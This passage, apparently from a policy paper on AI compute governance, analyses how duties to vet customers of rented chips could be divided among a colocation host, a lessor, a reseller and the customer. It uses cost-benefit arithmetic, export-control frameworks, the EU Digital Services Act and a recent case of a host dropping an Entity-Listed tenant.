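If H, L and R all have the same duty to identify D, none can claim that the job belonged to another firm, and if one makes a mistake, the others may still catch it. Many commenters on the 2021 outline of the cloud rule leaned towards equal duties when they asked Commerce to define "provider" as broadly as possible.

Lawyers give similar advice. Holland & Knight tells companies throughout the chip and AI supply chain to comply carefully with the new restrictions. In a guide written before the November rule, Greenberg Traurig suggests that even hosts should know which chips they house, who owns and uses them, and what they are used for. Because this advice is meant to keep clients out of trouble, a careful lawyer will recommend more checks than the law should require.

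Equal duties can fail even if everyone understands them. Suppose 10 per cent of would-be tenants are illicit. A check costs 4 per tenant and catches 60 per cent of the illicit ones, and every firm in the chain pays a penalty of 100 for each illicit tenant that gets through. If nobody else is checking, a check is worth this much to the firm that makes it:

0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6

That exceeds the cost, so the firm checks. But the first check leaves only 40 per cent of the illicit tenants for a second firm to find:

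0.10 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 100 = 2.4

The second firm would spend 4 on a check that saves it only 2.4, so it won't check unless an inspector forces it to. If each illicit tenant does 300 of harm to the public, the second check is worth 7.2, more than the 4 it costs, and should happen.

| Check | Illicit tenants caught per 1,000 applicants | Worth to the firm, per applicant | Worth to the public, per applicant | Cost, per applicant |
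|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| Second | 24 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Third | 9.6 | 0.96 | 2.88 | 4 |

The firms also have to guess which of them is making the first check. Suppose two firms each decide whether to check a tenant without seeing what the other does. If one firm checks with probability p, a check by the other is worth 6 − 3.6p, which equals the cost of 4 when p is 5/9. If both firms check at that rate, about 20 per cent of tenants (4/9 × 4/9) get no check.

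A government could raise the penalty to 300, so that each firm's interest matches the public's. The second firm would then check, but a third still wouldn't. At these numbers the third firm would be right, since it would spend 4 to prevent 2.88 of harm, but an equal duty would make it check anyway. If the harm were 1,000 per illicit tenant, the third check would prevent 9.6 of harm, so equal duties make more sense for a training run that might be catastrophic than for an ordinary breach of export law.

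All this assumes that the checks are independent. Three independent checks, each of which catches 60 per cent, together catch 93.6 per cent:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936

If three firms trust the same certificate, they catch 60 per cent between them, and the second and third add only paperwork. Compute firms could easily end up relying on the same documents in this way. R has D's papers, L would ask R for a copy, and H would ask L to confirm that somebody had looked at them, so a good forgery would get past all three.

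Each independent check is another chance to reject an honest customer. If each firm wrongly refused 5 per cent of honest customers, three firms checking independently would together refuse about 14 per cent.

### Each firm for the function it performs

The remaining option is to divide the work by what each firm does. The 2025 framework came close to this in its data-centre authorisation, which would have let approved companies receive large numbers of chips without a licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised the companies that own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them, as well as the one that provides "logical security", meaning control over who can log in.

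L owned the chips, so it would have applied. If L couldn't vouch for everything in the application, it would have had to name the other companies involved and might have had to get written assurances from them. H could have given one about the building, which needed windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. L could have counted the chips itself for the twice-yearly reports. Whoever ran the software would have had to keep logs of its use. Under the version for companies outside a list of close US allies, L would also have had to give BIS a list of its current customers twice a year.

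This was a mixed system, since L would have remained responsible for the whole and could have lost its approval if H's guards failed. It was never properly tested, because BIS didn't enforce the framework and has now removed the authorisation. It shows that regulators could describe a layered data centre in legal terms, but not whether the assurances would have been much use.

Heim and colleagues offer another way to divide the work. They give compute providers four roles: to secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers say and enforce the rules. They assign all four to one provider, but the roles separate quite naturally in a chain:

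- R identifies D, finds its owners and asks what it plans to do. R gives L the file before D receives a login.
- L confirms the main facts with D directly, records which servers D is using and takes them back if the answers don't hold up.
- H checks L, guards the servers and keeps a list of their serial numbers.
- The supplier checks L and its owners before the sale, and asks H to confirm that the chips arrived.
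- D tells the truth about its owners and its work, and reports anyone to whom it sublets.

This does best on Calabresi's test because each task goes to a firm that can do it cheaply. It also combines R's knowledge with L's power to act, so together they come much closer to meeting Kraakman's last two conditions than either does alone. The evidence is also more varied than three copies of one file, since R reads documents, L speaks to D and H looks at the machines. But H can't learn from a list of serial numbers that D's parent is in Shanghai, so only R and L are checking D's identity, and a convincing impostor could fool both.

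The strongest argument against dividing the work is that tasks can be missed where one firm's duties end and another's begin. R may treat its file as a formality because L will call D, while L may keep the call short because R has a file. A long list of separate duties also gives each firm's lawyers more to dispute.

A lawmaker can partly answer this by making L responsible by default for any task that no other firm has accepted in writing, and by barring L from handing over the servers until someone has done that task. The 2025 authorisation worked similarly, starting with the owner and making it account for everyone else. A default doesn't guarantee that R will do its work well, but it prevents both firms from claiming later that they thought the other was responsible.

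### Whether to exempt hosts

H doesn't choose D, can't see D's files and may not know that R exists. To identify every user behind every tenant, H would need customer lists that only its tenants hold, and they might reasonably refuse to share them with a landlord. H also earns much less from D's work than L does. At a hypothetical rent of $150 per kilowatt a month, H would earn about $810,000 for 1.8 megawatts over 90 days, roughly an eighth of what R pays L.

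The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives this position some support. Under the Act, a "mere conduit" is a service that only transmits other people's information or provides access to a communication network. It isn't liable for what passes through as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. H could argue that it is even more passive than a network operator, since it supplies electricity and floor space and may carry no data.

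The comparison helps H only in part. The Act concerns liability for illegal content, so it wouldn't excuse H from an export rule or a licensing law, and a firm that carries no data may not qualify as a conduit. Even a conduit must obey a court or authority's order to stop an infringement. Services that store users' information face stricter rules under the Act and can lose their protection if they learn of illegal activity and don't act promptly. If lawmakers borrowed the European approach for colocation, H wouldn't have to monitor D but would still have to obey orders, and perhaps to act if it clearly knew of illegal activity.

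The colocation host is the only firm in the chain that can independently confirm which servers are on site, and it can cut their power if the bare-metal lessor refuses to cooperate or disappears.

A recent case in Malaysia suggests that hosts can act against a tenant without seeing any workload. *Toxic Tenant* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the Singapore host DayOne is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that rented 18 megawatts. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. DayOne reportedly began calling its lenders the next day.

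Speedmatrix was DayOne's direct tenant, so DayOne only had to find one customer's name on a public list. This would have been much harder if Speedmatrix had rented servers from another tenant. DayOne also responded slowly, telling its lenders that the relationship would end within 90 days. Eighteen megawatts is ten times the load of L's cluster. If Speedmatrix filled that capacity with B200 servers and used them as D does, it could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

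DayOne may have had commercial reasons to act. According to the same post, it had put a share listing on hold and could revive it only after removing every link to Megaspeed. Citi and JPMorgan also reportedly added export-control wording to a proposed loan for another host, Bridge Data Centres, which had replaced its tenant Megaspeed in February. Where lenders already apply this much pressure, Kraakman's second condition is only partly met and hosts may need less legal pressure. But this pressure came after investigators had made Megaspeed notorious, and a bank would probably not worry about an obscure tenant.

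A complete exemption therefore seems too generous. There is a good case for excusing H from identifying D and inspecting its work, but not for excusing it from checking L, keeping a dated list of the servers, confirming to a supplier that they are still there, or obeying an order to disconnect them. The last four tasks need no access to D's data, and H already does most of them to run its business.

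A training licence might justify one more duty, installing a power meter that can detect training, but only after trials at a few working sites.

### Small resellers and size thresholds

Customer checks have fixed costs. A reseller has to write a programme, train somebody to run it and keep the records, whether it has one client or a hundred. Dividing Commerce's 2024 estimates of the total cost of its cloud proposal by its estimates of the number of firms gives about $11,000 to $93,000 a firm, assuming the lowest total goes with the lowest count and the highest with the highest. These are averages for US firms of all sizes, so they are only a rough guide to what a small reseller would pay.

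Suppose R adds 5 per cent to the $6.6 million it pays L. Its margin on D's lease would be about $330,000, so it could afford even the higher figure, though the cost would be noticeable. A reseller with one eight-chip server at the same prices would earn a margin of about $2,600 in 90 days. Even the lower figure is slightly more than its margin for a year, so it might close or ignore the rule.

Checks should depend on how much compute a customer rents, and small firms should not be exempt from them. R might have four employees and still control access to 1,024 chips, so an exemption would excuse the one firm that knows D. For a customer renting a few chips, R could record a verified name and a payment. The full inquiry into owners and purpose would begin at a higher level, somewhere below the export rule's 334 B200s, so that R has time to notice a customer approaching that number.

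Customers may try to stay under any threshold by splitting their orders. The 2025 framework's exception for small purchases handled this fairly well. It allowed each owner 26.9 million TPP a year, or 747 B200s, counting shipments from all suppliers together. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that it was still below the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. L couldn't have used the exception for its 1,024 chips, even by ordering half of them from a second supplier.

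A rental rule could copy this by requiring D to certify how much compute it rents in total, from all suppliers. If D lied, R and L would still hold a signed statement that a regulator could compare with other leases. Singapore's prosecutions over server exports show that a false statement can be an offence even if the underlying trade is lawful.

Several small resellers could share some of the remaining work by paying one company to check customers, which would lower the fixed cost for each. But they would then depend on a single certificate, so L should still speak directly to the customer before handing over a large cluster.

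### H, L, R and D under each allocation

Suppose again that D's ultimate parent is in China, that D wants all 1,024 chips outside the United States, and that it shows R forged papers for a Norwegian company. L bought the chips six months earlier.

| Who carries the duty | H | L | R | D | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that contracts with the user | Checks L | Checks R | Identifies D and refuses it if necessary | Gives R its papers | R believes the forgery, or belongs to D. If R learns the truth, it can't turn off the servers. |
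| The owner or lessor | None | Identifies D and takes the servers back if necessary | Gives L its file on D | Answers L's questions | L may rely on R's file and miss the forgery. It may never hear of a later sublease. |
| The chip supplier | Answers the supplier's questions | Shows the supplier its own and R's customer checks | Gives L its customer list | Discloses its owners | D arrives after the sale, so nobody checks until L's next order. Honest lessors may lose their supply. |
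| Every firm equally | Identifies D | Identifies D | Identifies D | Answers the same questions three times | All three may read the same forgery, or wait for one another. H pays for a check it can hardly make. |
| Each firm for its function | Checks L, lists the servers, disconnects them if ordered | Confirms D's identity, records its servers, suspends service, does any task nobody else has accepted | Identifies D, its owners and its purpose | Tells the truth about its owners, its use and anyone it sublets to | An impostor may deceive both R and L. Each may rely too much on the other. |

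None of the five allocations would stop D from splitting a larger job among 14 lessors, because each covers only a single chain and someone would still have to add up the leases.
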